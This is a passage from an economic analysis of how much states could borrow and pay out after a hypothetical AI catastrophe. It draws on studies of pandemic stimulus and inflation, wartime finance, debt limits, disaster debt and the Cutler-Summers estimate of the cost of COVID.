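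Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, had taken the opposite view in February 2021, warning that spending on this scale could cause "inflationary pressures of a kind we have not seen in a generation". The economist Jason Furman later made a similar point, summarised in a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. At the end of 2020 the American economy was producing about $650 billion less than it could, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The American Rescue Plan added $1.9 trillion, nearly three times as much, and households already had about $1.5 trillion in extra savings from the previous year's support.

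Inflation was much closer to Summers's warning than to the 0.3-point forecast. This is good evidence against the forecast's shallow straight line, but it doesn't show that Summers was right about the cause, because energy prices and supply problems also raised prices.

### Energy prices and shortages

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, tried to separate these causes in 2023. They built a model of how prices, wages and expectations of inflation affect one another, and used it to trace American inflation to particular shocks. Energy prices, food prices and shortages of goods accounted for most of it. The tight job market contributed little at first, but its share grew later and its effect was likely to last longer.

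*Do Deficits Cause Inflation?* (Hazell and Hobler, 2025) lists Bernanke and Blanchard's work among the studies in which deficits were not an important cause of inflation. That reading goes too far, because Bernanke and Blanchard's method takes shortages as given and does not identify what caused them. A shortage of cars can arise because factories lack computer chips or because more people want cars, and in 2021 both were happening. If stimulus increased purchases of goods without increasing production, as de Soyres and colleagues found, some of the inflation that Bernanke and Blanchard attribute to shortages also came from the spending.

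American stimulus raised world demand for oil somewhat, but it had nothing to do with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which also pushed up energy prices. A large part of the inflation in 2022, particularly in Europe, would have happened whatever governments had spent.

The Federal Reserve's policy may also have raised inflation. In August 2020 it announced that it would let inflation run above its 2 percent target for a while to make up for earlier years below it. *Tempting FAIT* (Duncan, Martínez García and Miller, 2025) compared American inflation with an estimate of what it would have been without this change, and found that the new policy raised consumer price inflation by about 1 percentage point and core inflation by 0.5 points. It is unclear whether to add this to the effect of the spending. Government spending raises prices more when the central bank tolerates higher inflation, so the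 other estimates may already include some of the policy's effect.

### The fiscal theory of inflation

Most economists explain inflation by comparing what people want to buy with what an economy can produce. The fiscal theory of the price level starts from government debt instead. A bond is worth something because people expect the government to collect enough in taxes to repay it. For this to add up across all the debt, the following must hold:

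**debt ÷ price level = value today of expected future primary surpluses**

A primary surplus is a positive primary balance. Suppose a government owes $100 billion and people expect future surpluses worth $100 billion. It then borrows another $10 billion and gives the money away, and nobody expects higher taxes or spending cuts to pay for it. The debt is now $110 billion, but the expected surpluses are still worth only $100 billion. People try to buy goods rather than hold the bonds, which drives up prices. Once prices have risen by 10 percent, the $110 billion of debt is worth what $100 billion was before, which again equals the value of the expected surpluses.

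Economists call the extra $10 billion "unfunded". If people had expected the government to raise taxes later, the right-hand side would also have grown by $10 billion, and prices would not have had to rise. Under this theory, two equally large payouts can therefore have very different effects on inflation.

The central bank must also allow prices to rise. In the model built by Bianchi, Faccini and Melosi (2023), the central bank fights inflation from ordinary causes but accepts inflation from unfunded spending. When they fitted the model to data, unfunded spending accounted for most of the movement in inflation. After the pandemic, it helped the recovery but also raised inflation persistently. Using only data available at the time, the model also predicted that the American Rescue Plan would be inflationary, which is a better test than explaining inflation afterwards. However, nobody can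 directly observe which spending people regard as unfunded. They had to infer it from how the economy behaved, and a different model could split the same data differently between funded and unfunded spending.

Barro and Bianchi (2023), in *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2023*, tested the theory on 37 mostly rich countries, treating the 17 that use the euro as one economy. If inflation is going to pay for spending by shrinking the debt, then a country with a lot of debt needs less inflation to raise the same sum. So does a country with long-term debt, because its bondholders are stuck with the old interest rate for longer. They put this in a formula:

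**extra inflation per year = share paid by inflation × extra spending ÷ (debt ratio × duration)**

Duration is the average time until the payments on the debt fall due, about five years for American debt and ten to twelve for British debt, according to the Barro and Bianchi slides. Inflation paid for an estimated 80 percent of the extra spending, leaving about 20 percent to taxes or spending cuts. For a country with debt of 100 percent of GDP and a duration of five years, extra spending of 10 percent of GDP would then add 0.8 × 10 ÷ 5, or 1.6 points, to inflation each year. Over the four years in the study, this would raise prices by about 6.5 percent.

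Barro and Bianchi found that countries with more debt had less inflation after spending the same amount, and that spending alone explained inflation much less well than spending divided by debt and its duration. This supports the theory, because on the usual view of inflation there is no particular reason why more debt should have meant less inflation.

The 80 percent figure is much less secure. An earlier version of the paper, *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2022*, put the share at 40 to 50 percent. The new version added a year of inflation data and counted extra spending only in 2020 and 2021, and the estimate nearly doubled. The comparison covers only 21 economies. The simple form of the theory also assumes that prices adjust freely and that central banks cooperate, but central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022. The paper's slides predict that high inflation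 in the UK will last as long as the debt's duration, which is at least a decade, but British inflation was back to about 2 percent by mid-2024, before rising again.

### How much bondholders lose

The mechanism in the fiscal theory works even if the theory is wrong about what caused the inflation. Any unexpected rise in prices reduces what a government's debt is worth. Suppose debt equals 100 percent of GDP and consists entirely of long-term bonds that pay fixed interest. If prices unexpectedly rise by 10 percent, the bonds pay the same number of dollars, but each dollar buys less:

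**100 ÷ 1.10 = 90.9**

Bondholders have lost about 9 percent of GDP, and the government owes that much less in real terms. An inflation surprise of this size is realistic, since American prices rose by about 18 percent between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, which left them roughly 11 percent higher than if inflation had stayed at 2 percent a year.

Bondholders lose less when much of the debt is short-term. A lender whose bond matures next month gets the money back and can demand a higher interest rate before lending again. If a third of the debt matured within a year, as in the United States, and its holders lost nothing, the other bondholders would lose about 6 percent of GDP. Bonds that the central bank has bought also behave like short-term debt.

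Governments gain nothing from inflation on index-linked bonds, because the payments rise with prices. If a tenth of the debt in the example were index-linked, in addition to the third that is short-term, the loss would fall to about 5 percent of GDP. Roughly a quarter of British government debt is index-linked. With that share and no short-term debt, a 10 percent surprise would cost bondholders just under 7 percent of GDP, and the government would have to pay more on the indexed quarter.

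If a government paid out 20 percent of GDP and prices ended up 10 percent higher than expected, bondholders would thus pay for a quarter to just under half of the payout. Many bondholders are pension funds and banks, so the cost would fall on ordinary savers who may have had nothing to do with the disaster. Inflation would also hurt victims if the government fixed their compensation as a sum of money and paid it years later, as it probably would for injuries and destroyed property. A payment of $100,000 would then buy about 9 percent less.

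A government cannot count on repeatedly using inflation to reduce the real cost of its debt. This works only when lenders do not expect the inflation, and lenders who have just lost money to it will ask for higher interest in case it happens again. The gain also disappears if the government keeps running large deficits, as the United States has.

### Evidence from car sales and a Senate election

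Comparisons between countries can never rule out causes other than spending. Two studies of the United States partly avoid this problem by examining much narrower events.

Chicago Booth Review's *How Much Did COVID Stimulus Checks Spur Inflation?* (2026) describes how David Berger, Geoffrey Gee, Nick Turner and Eric Zwick studied cars, which households often buy when they receive extra money. The rules for pandemic payments resembled those for the child tax credit, so neighbourhoods that had received more from the credit in 2018 were likely to receive larger payments in 2020 and 2021. The researchers compared car registrations there with registrations in places where the payments were smaller.

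People in places with larger payments bought more cars. Nationally, the payments added more than 5 million purchases of new and used vehicles between 2020 and 2022, but they explain less than a fifth of the rise in car prices. By the researchers' calculation, households had about 8 percent more income over two years because of the payments. That should have raised the average car price by 1 to 2.5 percent, but prices rose by 25 percent. The researchers attribute the rest to supply shortages, low interest rates, easier credit, other savings and a temporary preference for goods over services. Buyers of new cars also traded in their old ones, which helped hold down used-car prices.

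This is strong evidence that the payments increased sales, but weaker evidence about prices, because carmakers and dealers compete across the whole country. If payments in one neighbourhood raise car prices everywhere, comparing neighbourhoods will miss the increase, so the price estimate depends more on the researchers' calculation of how buyers and sellers respond. The study also covers only payments to households, not unemployment benefits or business loans, and it treats low interest rates as a separate cause, though they were part of the same emergency response. So "less than a fifth" is not an estimate of the share of all American inflation caused by all pandemic spending.

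Hazell and Hobler studied the effect of the Georgia Senate elections on 5 January 2021. Democrats won two seats, which gave them control of the Senate and made a large relief law much more likely. Hazell and Hobler used investment banks' estimates of how much the deficit would grow as a result, and used bond and other market prices to measure how much investors' inflation forecasts changed over the same short period. Oil prices and supply chains were unlikely to change much for other reasons in that time, so the jump in forecasts probably reflects the expected spending.

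Hazell and Hobler estimate that an extra deficit of 1 percent of GDP raises prices by 0.19 percent over two years. Congress passed stimulus worth about 13 percent of GDP in December 2020 and March 2021, which by this estimate raised prices by about 2.5 percent. They conclude that the 2021 deficits caused around a third of inflation in 2021 and 2022. Consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over those two years, and 2.5 percent is well under a third of that, so they presumably mean a third of the inflation above its normal rate.

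The method has a clear advantage over comparing countries, but it depends on one election and on investors having understood what the spending would do. Investors did not foresee most of the inflation that came. In March 2021, bond prices still implied that inflation would average about 2.5 percent over the next five years (Rowley 2025, *Why the Fed Moves Slowly on Inflation and Rates*). If investors underestimated the effect of the spending as well as the supply problems, the true figure is higher than 0.19 percent. The estimates have also changed a lot between versions. An early draft of *Do Deficits Cause Inflation?* (Hazell and Hobler 2024) put the effect of the higher deficits at 7.1 percent, though it used investors' expectations over ten years instead of two.

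### Why the answers differ

The estimates differ partly because the 0.3-point figure covers one law and the 2.6-point figure covers two years of spending. Rowley calculates that laws passed before the American Rescue Plan accounted for about three-quarters of the $4.6 trillion that pandemic laws added to deficits in 2020 and 2021. He also points out that consumer spending, excluding the most extreme months, grew as fast before the plan as after it. Inflation rose after March 2021, but by then households were also spending money they had received in 2020. A study that attributes all the inflation to the last law therefore overstates how much inflation each dollar caused. If a study covers only that law, it leaves out any inflation caused by the earlier ones and makes the whole response look less inflationary than it was.

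When a study's data end matters just as much. At the end of 2021, inflation was clearly higher in the United States than in Europe, and American spending was the natural explanation. By October 2022, inflation was above 10 percent in both the euro area and the UK, higher than the American peak. This shows how much inflation a country could have without payments to households as large as America's. Most of the European inflation came from energy, however, so it does not overturn the earlier finding on core inflation.

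Inflation then fell almost everywhere. The San Francisco Fed's *International Influences on U.S. Inflation* (2024) notes that inflation rose and fell similarly across many countries, and suggests that trade links contribute to this. Energy prices and supply chains are the most likely common causes, which favours Bernanke and Blanchard's account. American stimulus could also have contributed by raising prices abroad, as de Soyres and colleagues estimated for Canada. If so, comparing countries understates the effect of the stimulus, because some of the inflation it caused appears in the comparison countries.

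The hardest disagreement to settle is about what the central bank would have done. The Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero for about a year after inflation began to rise, and started raising it only when inflation was close to 8 percent. If it had acted earlier, the same spending would have caused less inflation. Sumner, in *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique*, expects it to act earlier next time, because it saw what went wrong in 2021. He also reports a study by Gabriel Fritsch and Zachary Mazlish that used language models to identify unexpected changes in American fiscal policy from 1947 to 2025, and found strong evidence that such changes raise inflation. So the link between spending and prices is probably not unique to the pandemic, though its strength depends on the central bank.

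Fiscal theorists disagree about what to expect next. Bianchi's slides in *Fiscal Inflation* leave open whether the United States has returned to a system in which government finances drive inflation, or whether the pandemic was a single emergency that produced a quick recovery. If the country has returned to such a system, people might expect any new payout to be unfunded, and prices could rise sooner. If the pandemic was a single emergency, the government could borrow for another one without much inflation, as long as people believed it would repay the debt later.

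### The inflation cost of 10 percent of GDP

The table converts the main estimates to the same amount of spending. The two rows for all American spending show the estimated effect divided by 22 percent of GDP, based on Rowley's figure of $4.6 trillion. The conversion is rough because the studies measure spending differently.

| Study | Spending covered | Estimated effect | Effect per 10% of GDP |
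|---|---|---|---|
| Barnichon and colleagues | American Rescue Plan | Just over 0.5% on prices in two years | About 0.6% on prices |
| Hazell and Hobler | US deficits in 2021 | 0.19% on prices in two years for each 1% of GDP | 1.9% on prices |
| de Soyres and colleagues | US spending in 2020–21 | 2.6 points in the year to February 2022 | About 1.2 points for one year |
| Jordà and colleagues | US support beyond that of less generous countries | 3 points by the end of 2021 | At least 1.4 points for one year |
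| Barro and Bianchi | Extra spending in 21 economies | Inflation paid for about 80% of it | About 6.5% on prices in four years |

The lowest estimate depends on a straight-line relationship that failed in 2021 and 2022, and the highest depends on a share that nearly doubled between drafts. The middle three are closer to each other than they look. If the extra inflation in the two cross-country studies lasted one to two years, it raised prices by about 1 to 3 percent, a range that also contains Hazell and Hobler's estimate. De Soyres and colleagues' own measure of spending would give about 2 percentage points for one year, which is higher than the figure in the table, because it includes a smaller rise in American spending than Rowley's does. That would still fit the range if the effect faded quickly.

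If each 10 percent of GDP in spending raised prices by 1 to 3 percent, the American response of about 22 percent of GDP raised them by roughly 2 to 7 percent. By the end of 2023, prices had risen about 11 percent more than normal, so the spending probably caused between a fifth and three-fifths of the excess. That range is too wide to show whether the spending caused most of it. If it did, that would be a reason to treat the response as the most a state could safely pay.

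By the same arithmetic, a new payout of 20 percent of GDP would raise prices by 2 to 6 percent. But extra spending can put idle workers and factories to work without raising prices much. In early 2021 the United States had idle capacity worth about 3 percent of GDP, on the official estimate that Furman used. Spending that much might have caused little inflation, while most of any further spending would have had to go on goods and services that the economy was already struggling to produce. The average inflation per dollar therefore rises as the payout grows, and a payout of 40 percent of GDP could raise prices by much more than twice as much as one of 20 percent.

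People's expectations could make inflation rise faster still. Duncan and colleagues found that long-term inflation expectations stayed fairly stable after 2020. This probably kept the surge in inflation temporary. American inflation had been low for decades before that surge, but it was about 4 percent in fiscal 2026. If another surge convinced workers and firms that high inflation was normal, workers would demand higher wages and firms would raise prices in advance. The central bank would then need higher interest rates to bring inflation down while the government was borrowing.

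An AI catastrophe that destroyed productive capacity would make the inflation worse, but other factors could reduce it. Full compensation for deaths and damaged property would take years to assess, so the money would reach the economy more slowly than pandemic cheques did. Frightened households might save much of what they received, as many did in 2020, though they spent a good part of it when the fear passed. A government could also announce from the start which taxes would eventually pay for the compensation. On the fiscal theory, this would remove much of the cause of the inflation. On the ordinary view, it would help once the taxes began to reduce what people could spend.

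## Comparisons with wars and with poorer countries

The United States raised far more money in the Second World War than in the pandemic. Its extra wartime spending exceeded a year's GDP, though this took almost four years and economic controls that would be hard to repeat. Most poorer countries could not match the American response in 2020. The United States could therefore probably pay at least as much as it spent in the pandemic if it had several years to do so, while many low-income countries probably could not pay much more than they did then.

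### How the United States paid for two world wars

Hall and Sargent (2025), in *Fiscal Consequences of the US War on COVID*, compare the pandemic with four earlier American wars. They express federal spending, taxes, borrowing and other items as shares of GDP and average each over the five years before an emergency. They then add up how far each item rose above that average until the emergency ended. The yearly averages in the table are their totals divided by the length of each emergency.

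| | First World War (20 months) | Second World War (45 months) | COVID-19 (24 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spending, share of one year's GDP | 36.9% | 116.5% | 20.1% |
| Average per year | 22% | 31% | 10% |
| Share of cost met by taxes | 20.8% | 30.2% | 1.0% |
| By debt | 74.3% | 46.0% | 68.9% |
| By money creation | 6.9% | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| By inflation | 1.8% | 5.1% | 15.9% |

The inflation row shows how much rising prices reduced existing debt relative to GDP while the emergency lasted. Economic growth and smaller items account for the rest. The cost in the last four rows also includes payments to bondholders and private assets that the Federal Reserve bought, which added 5.6 percent of GDP in the pandemic.

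The split between debt and money depends on whether bank reserves count as debt or as money. The table counts them as debt because they have earned interest since 2008. Counting them as money would raise money creation's share in the pandemic to 86.6 percent and reduce debt's share to almost nothing. Taxes would still have paid for only 1 percent. *Three world wars*, an earlier paper (Hall and Sargent 2022), gave slightly different figures for the pandemic, with extra spending of 21.4 percent of GDP and a tax share of 3.5 percent.

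All the American pandemic relief laws together cost nearly the same share of GDP as the government spent on war production in 1943 alone (Romer 2021, *The Fiscal Policy Response to the Pandemic*).

### Which wartime methods a state could use again

The wartime government had years to raise the money. People who lost their income in an AI catastrophe could not wait that long, but compensation for deaths, injuries and destroyed property takes years to assess anyway. A state that owed 60 percent of GDP in compensation could pay 12 percent a year for five years, less than the roughly 14 percent that the United States paid out in its peak pandemic year.

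Higher taxes are the easiest wartime method to copy. After both world wars, the US government collected enough tax to run primary surpluses for years. President Harry Truman paid for the Korean War almost entirely from taxes, partly because war bonds he had bought as an army officer in the First World War had later plunged in value. After the pandemic, taxes did not rise relative to GDP. Hall and Sargent calculate that US primary deficits from 2022 to 2024 would by themselves have raised the debt-to-GDP ratio by 9.4 percentage points, but growth and inflation more than offset them. A tax rise after an AI catastrophe would reduce borrowing and inflation, but most of the revenue would arrive after the first emergency payments, and a damaged economy would generate less of it.

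Price controls and rationing are less useful for paying compensation than for fighting a war. In the Second World War they limited what households could buy, which left more labour and materials for weapons. Prices jumped when the government lifted the controls in 1946, so the controls had postponed much of the inflation. A state could ration fuel or food after an attack on power stations or supply chains, and that might be the fairest way to share them. But a government that compensates people for a destroyed house or factory wants them to be able to replace it, and rationing would stop them from spending the money.

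Wartime savers also had few alternatives to government bonds, because there was little to buy and they could not invest abroad, and they faced social pressure to lend. From 1942 the Federal Reserve fixed the interest rates on Treasury securities, so lenders could not demand higher rates as the debt grew. Private investors at home bought about four-fifths of the new federal debt between September 1939 and December 1945. The Federal Reserve bought only 7 percent of it, compared with about half of the new debt in the pandemic.

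These savers later bore much of the cost. By 1951, inflation had reduced the value of a typical portfolio of Treasury securities to about 70 percent of what it had been before the war. The government's debt to private investors fell from 90 percent of GDP in 1945 to 36 percent in 1960. In Hall and Sargent's breakdown, inflation reduced the ratio by 39 percentage points, growth by 16 and primary surpluses by 13, while payments to bondholders added 14.

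Hall and Sargent think it would be harder to impose such losses today. Much of the debt matures sooner, and the Federal Reserve holds many of the long-term bonds. Private investors own fewer savings bonds that they cannot resell, and they can easily buy foreign assets instead. A government could restore some of the old restrictions by limiting transfers abroad or requiring banks to hold its bonds. But lenders might well conclude that the government could no longer borrow on ordinary terms, which would make its next loan more expensive.

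### Why the wartime figure may be too high

The United States began the Second World War with federal debt of less than half of GDP, counting bonds held by government agencies. By the same measure, its debt was 107 percent of GDP in December 2019. During the war, US factories were far from the fighting and the economy grew quickly. That growth covered 7.6 percent of the war's cost by making existing debt smaller relative to GDP. An AI catastrophe that destroyed factories or stopped power supplies would be more like a war on a country's own territory.

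Looking only at winners with working tax systems also overstates what states can pay for. During and after the American Revolution, the government persistently spent more than it collected. Its paper dollars fell to less than one cent of a Spanish silver dollar, and its 6 percent bonds fell to between 10 and 20 cents on the dollar. In revolutionary France, prices rose by 1,040 percent between 1789 and 1795. Both governments kept paying people, but the money lost most of its value.

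The Second World War is good evidence that lenders and taxpayers can provide more than they did in 2020, but weaker evidence that a state could pay out a full year's GDP in compensation. Wartime governments bought goods that their economies could already produce or could soon produce, whereas compensation gives people money to buy goods that may not exist yet.

### What poorer countries could borrow in 2020

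The wartime record concerns one very rich country. The IMF (2021) gives the following averages for government finances in the first year of the pandemic, all as shares of GDP:

| Group | Deficit, 2019 | Deficit, 2020 | Increase | Government debt, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 2.9% | 11.7% | 8.8 points | 120.1% |
| Emerging market economies | 4.7% | 9.8% | 5.1 points | 64.4% |
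| Low-income developing countries | 3.9% | 5.5% | 1.6 points | 49.5% |

The gap in help for households and firms was wider than the gap in deficits. In advanced economies, higher spending and lower revenue contributed about equally to the increase in deficits. In the other two groups, most of the increase came from a collapse in revenue. A government that borrows to replace lost taxes can keep schools open and pay its staff, but it has nothing extra to give to people who have lost their jobs.

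Low-income countries had the lowest debt ratios but borrowed least because of the terms on which they could borrow. The IMF reports that borrowing was hardest for countries with high debt, large sums to refinance or a large share of foreign debt. Debt in foreign currency is especially dangerous in a disaster. If a government owes dollars and its own currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the debt rises by a quarter in local money, and its central bank cannot create dollars to repay it.

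Part of the difference reflects how much countries needed to borrow. Lower output added 9.8 points to the average debt ratio in advanced economies but only 3.1 points in low-income countries, so recessions in low-income countries may have required less borrowing. Alberola, Arslan and colleagues (2021), in *Fiscal response to the COVID‐19 crisis in advanced and emerging market economies*, note that emerging economies entered the crisis later, but also attribute these economies' weaker response in the first months to narrower fiscal space (less room to borrow).

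Countries within each group also differed widely, and the averages give more weight to bigger economies. Brazil's deficit rose from 5.9 to 13.4 percent of GDP, as large as Britain's, and South Africa's rose from 5.3 to 12.2 percent. Nigeria's rose only from 4.8 to 5.8 percent. Some middle-income countries can evidently borrow a great deal in an emergency.

### Whether lenders or politicians set the limit

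A government's fiscal response may be small because nobody would lend to it or because it chose not to borrow. Romer and Romer (2019), in *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises*, tried to separate these explanations for 30 mostly rich countries between 1980 and 2017. After a financial crisis, countries with low debt expanded their budgets, while those with high debt often cut spending or raised taxes and then had deeper, longer slumps.

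High debt predicted the cuts almost as strongly after the analysis took account of interest rates, credit ratings and IMF bailouts, which it should not have done if lenders had forced the cuts. Christina and David Romer also read reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, on the four years after each of 22 severe crises. Spain and Italy cut their deficits after 2008 because they had trouble borrowing, while the UK and Austria did so by choice. In roughly half of the cases of austerity, policymakers' ideas mattered more than pressure from lenders.

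This pattern changed in 2020. Romer examined the same 30 countries' budget measures up to the end of July, leaving out loan guarantees. The average package was 5.2 percent of GDP, compared with 1.4 percent in the early part of the 2008 financial crisis. Countries with more debt did not spend less. A debt ratio 100 percentage points higher was associated with a package larger by about 0.6 percent of GDP, a difference well within the margin of error.

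Credit ratings predicted the size of a country's package much better. At a given level of debt, a country rated AA had a package about 1.4 percentage points of GDP larger than a country rated A. Romer concludes that the ability to borrow mattered more than concern about debt. She acknowledges that governments may have stopped worrying about debt only because they were terrified of the virus.

The result is limited because countries with good ratings often also have high incomes and efficient administrations, which may themselves lead to larger packages. The data also cover only the first few months and hardly any poor countries. Among the large euro countries, the old pattern partly held. Germany and Austria, with low debt, had packages of about 8 percent of GDP, while Greece and Italy, with high debt, had about 3 percent. These countries share a central bank, so none of them can rely on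 its own central bank to buy its bonds.

A state's debt ratio alone is a poor guide to whether it could fund a payout after an AI catastrophe. Politicians might refuse to borrow even if lenders were willing to lend. In 2021, Romer worried that pandemic debt would discourage American governments from later spending, even though demand for their bonds remained strong.

### How economists estimate a debt limit

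Economists have tried to calculate how much a state could owe before lenders refused. The simplest version uses the largest primary surplus that a government could sustain:

**debt limit ≈ largest lasting primary surplus ÷ (r − g)**

Suppose a government could keep up a surplus of 3 percent of GDP. If the interest rate is 1 point above the growth rate, the surplus can support debt of 300 percent of GDP. With a gap of 2 points the limit falls to 150 percent, and with 3 points to 100 percent. Above the limit, interest adds more to the debt ratio each year than growth and the surplus remove, so the ratio keeps rising. If the interest rate stays below the growth rate, this calculation gives no limit.

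Jonathan Ostry, Atish Ghosh and their co-authors at the IMF estimated the surplus from what governments had done. Governments usually improve their primary balance as debt rises. At very high debt the improvement slows, because each further tax rise or spending cut is harder to get accepted, which they called "fiscal fatigue". The debt limit is the point beyond which the primary balance can no longer keep up with interest. As a country approaches it, lenders demand higher rates to cover the risk of default, so the limit is lower than it would be at a fixed interest rate.

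Huixin Bi and Eric Leeper started from how much a government could collect in taxes. Raising tax rates increases revenue only up to a point, after which people work less or avoid more tax. Their "fiscal limit" is today's value of all future primary surpluses if tax rates are set at that point. Future productivity and government spending are uncertain, so the limit is a range of possible values, each with a probability. A debt with a small chance of default in good times might have a large one in a recession.

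Both methods could be badly wrong in an emergency. A frightened population may accept higher taxes than past peacetime budgets imply, as the tax rises of the Second World War suggest. Voters probably wouldn't tolerate revenue-maximising taxes for long. In September 2010 Ostry and his co-authors estimated that Greece and Japan both had little or no room left to borrow. Greece had already needed a bailout that May, but Japan went on borrowing, and its gross debt reached 256 percent of GDP in 2020.

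The gap between interest rates and growth causes the most trouble because it can change within a few years. In May 2020, Money and Banking's *Fiscal space has limits too* gave good reasons to expect interest rates to stay low relative to growth, but questioned whether governments could respond to the next shock after another rise in debt. Bond yields have since risen by several percentage points. An AI catastrophe could raise yields and reduce growth at the same time, which might suddenly bring a government close to a borrowing limit that had looked distant a week earlier.

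### Public debt after natural disasters

Earthquakes and storms resemble a sudden AI catastrophe more than wars do, though most are far smaller relative to the economy. Terrones and Tol (2022), in *Relevance of financial development and fiscal stability in dealing with disasters*, summarise a study by Koetsier of 163 countries from 1971 to 2014. The study compared each country that suffered an extreme disaster with a weighted mix of other countries whose debt had previously followed a similar path. Disasters raised government debt by an average of 11.3 percent of GDP. The median was 6.8 percent, because a few very bad cases, some above 20 percent, pulled up the average. Terrones and Tol also cite a study by Klomp, which found that a disaster raised the probability of default by about 3 percentage points.

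Debt can rise by less than the damage because the state leaves much of the loss with the victims, so a modest rise in debt doesn't prove that the state coped well. Two hurricanes in Belize caused damage worth 33 and 30 percent of GDP, but the direct cost to the government was $50 million, a small part of the damage.

In *Earthquakes, floods, and fiscal resilience*, Draganić, Srdelić and Davila-Fernandez (2026) simulated how a severe disaster in 2026 would affect government debt in Croatia and Slovenia. They modelled the Croatian disaster on the 2020 Zagreb earthquake, which did damage worth about 12 percent of GDP. In 2034, Croatia's debt would be between 64.5 and 70.4 percent of GDP, against 52.7 percent without the disaster. Severe floods would raise Slovenia's debt to between 83 and 95 percent of GDP, against about 75 percent without them. More room to borrow beforehand reduced the extra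 debt but did not eliminate it.

These ranges include a deliberately harsh simulation in which the shocks recur every year. Croatia did better in practice. Its debt reached 86 percent of GDP in 2020, after the pandemic and two large earthquakes, then fell to 58 percent by 2024 as the economy recovered and prices rose. Other small countries might grow more slowly.

Some governments prepare for disasters by selling catastrophe bonds. If a specified disaster occurs, investors lose some or all of their money, and the state keeps it to pay for relief without adding to its debt. This works for an earthquake because instruments can measure its strength within minutes. An AI catastrophe has no such obvious trigger, and a bond that paid only after an investigation would help little in the first months.

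### Where the pandemic figure is a minimum and where it is a maximum

The United States could probably pay at least its pandemic total of about 22 percent of GDP, if the catastrophe left most of the economy working. With higher taxes, it could plausibly pay two or three times as much over five years. It is much less certain that it could pay more than the pandemic total within the first few months, because most of the wartime methods take time to set up.

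The UK and Japan could probably also exceed their pandemic totals over several years, though higher interest bills leave them less margin. The pandemic figure may be nearer to a maximum for a heavily indebted euro country such as Italy, because a larger payout would depend on the European Central Bank and other euro governments. Brazil and South Africa showed that some emerging economies can run very large deficits for a year, but a disaster that hit only one such country might drive its lenders away.

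Most low-income countries probably borrowed close to as much in 2020 as they could on tolerable terms. Their deficits also rose very little per person. In a country with a GDP of $1,500 a person, an increase of 1.6 percent of GDP is $24 a person. The American deficit rose by about 10 percent of GDP, or around $6,000 a person.

An AI system that a foreign company built, and that their own government had no power to regulate, could harm people in such countries. Their government could not fund compensation through its own borrowing, and the victims' own country would have to repay any emergency loans from the IMF. Compensation would have to come from the developer, from the developer's home state or from an international fund. A national backstop like the ones proposed in the United States would help them only if the law explicitly covered harm abroad.

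Rich states could easily afford to compensate a small country for an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe cost a country with a GDP of $50 billion a fifth of its yearly output, full compensation would be $10 billion, or about 0.03 percent of American GDP in 2026. The obstacle would be that no foreign government had promised to pay.

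## Money paid against harm suffered

A state that repeated its pandemic spending after an AI catastrophe could still leave most victims uncompensated. American relief replaced most of the income people lost in 2020 and 2021, but paid almost nothing for deaths and lasting illness, which were probably the larger loss. The pandemic also left factories and power stations undamaged, so there were eventually goods to buy with the money, but an AI catastrophe might not leave them intact.

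### How Cutler and Summers reached $16 trillion

The best-known estimate of the harm dates from October 2020. Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, put the cost to the United States at $16.1 trillion, assuming that the country would largely contain the virus by autumn 2021. David Cutler is a Harvard health economist, and Lawrence Summers is the former Treasury secretary who later warned about inflation. Their *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* sets out four parts:

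- **Lost output, $7.6 trillion:** they took the Congressional Budget Office's GDP forecasts from before and after the virus arrived, and added up the gap between them for every year to 2030.
- **Premature deaths, $4.4 trillion:** they expected 450,000 COVID-19 deaths by autumn 2021, plus 40 percent for extra deaths from other causes. They valued each of these roughly 625,000 deaths at $7 million.
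- **Lasting illness, $2.6 trillion:** they expected 3.2 million people to survive severe disease, a third of them with long-term complications. They valued each such case at 35 percent of $7 million.
- **Mental health, $1.6 trillion:** surveys suggested that 79 million more adults had symptoms of anxiety or depression than in 2019. They assumed the symptoms would last one year and cost $20,000 a person.

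The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Cutler and Summers chose a cautious figure, and at the $10 million common in environmental and health policy, the deaths would have cost about $6.3 trillion.

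A much lower value is also defensible. Nearly four-fifths of the deaths in the appendix were among people aged 65 or over, and Cutler and Summers valued each the same as the death of a 30-year-old. In their mental health calculation, they valued a healthy year at $100,000. At that rate, $7 million equals seventy healthy years, far more than most of the victims had left.

The lost output figure is in 2012 dollars and would be about $1 trillion higher in 2020 prices. Cutler and Summers put the total at 90 percent of annual GDP, but that is true only if GDP is measured in 2012 dollars. In 2020 prices the share is closer to 80 percent. The mental health figure compares two different surveys, so some of the apparent increase may come from differences in how they collected answers.

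### What later data did to the estimate

Output recovered much faster than forecasters expected. In July 2020 the Congressional Budget Office expected GDP in 2021 to be $1.2 trillion below its pre-pandemic forecast. The actual gap was less than $300 billion in the same prices, and the total loss by the end of 2022 was under $2 trillion. Relief spending contributed to the faster recovery, so it reduced the harm left to compensate.

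In 2023, the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center published a far higher estimate. The center projected that the pandemic would reduce output from 2020 to 2023 by $14 trillion, from $117 trillion to $103 trillion, an average shortfall of 12 percent. A loss that large is hard to believe, because even in 2020 output was only about 5 percent below the Congressional Budget Office's earlier forecast. Two of the researchers, Hlávka and Rose (2023), pointed out that the estimate also leaves out deaths, long COVID and children's lost learning.

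The health losses were larger than Cutler and Summers had forecast. More than 1.1 million Americans had died of COVID-19 by May 2023, a loss of at least $7.7 trillion at $7 million per death. The original estimate of $2.6 trillion for lasting illness assumed that only hospital patients would have lasting problems. Cutler (2022) called that figure a guess and revised it, using data that implied at least 9.6 million people had three or more long COVID symptoms. Slides in NIHCM's *The Economic Burden of long Covid* give Cutler's new estimate as $3.8 trillion, including lost earnings and medical spending.

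That figure depends heavily on how long people stay ill. Fortune, reporting on a research review, says studies of recovery are "sparse and inconsistent", though the closest ones found that only 7 to 10 percent of patients had fully recovered after two years.

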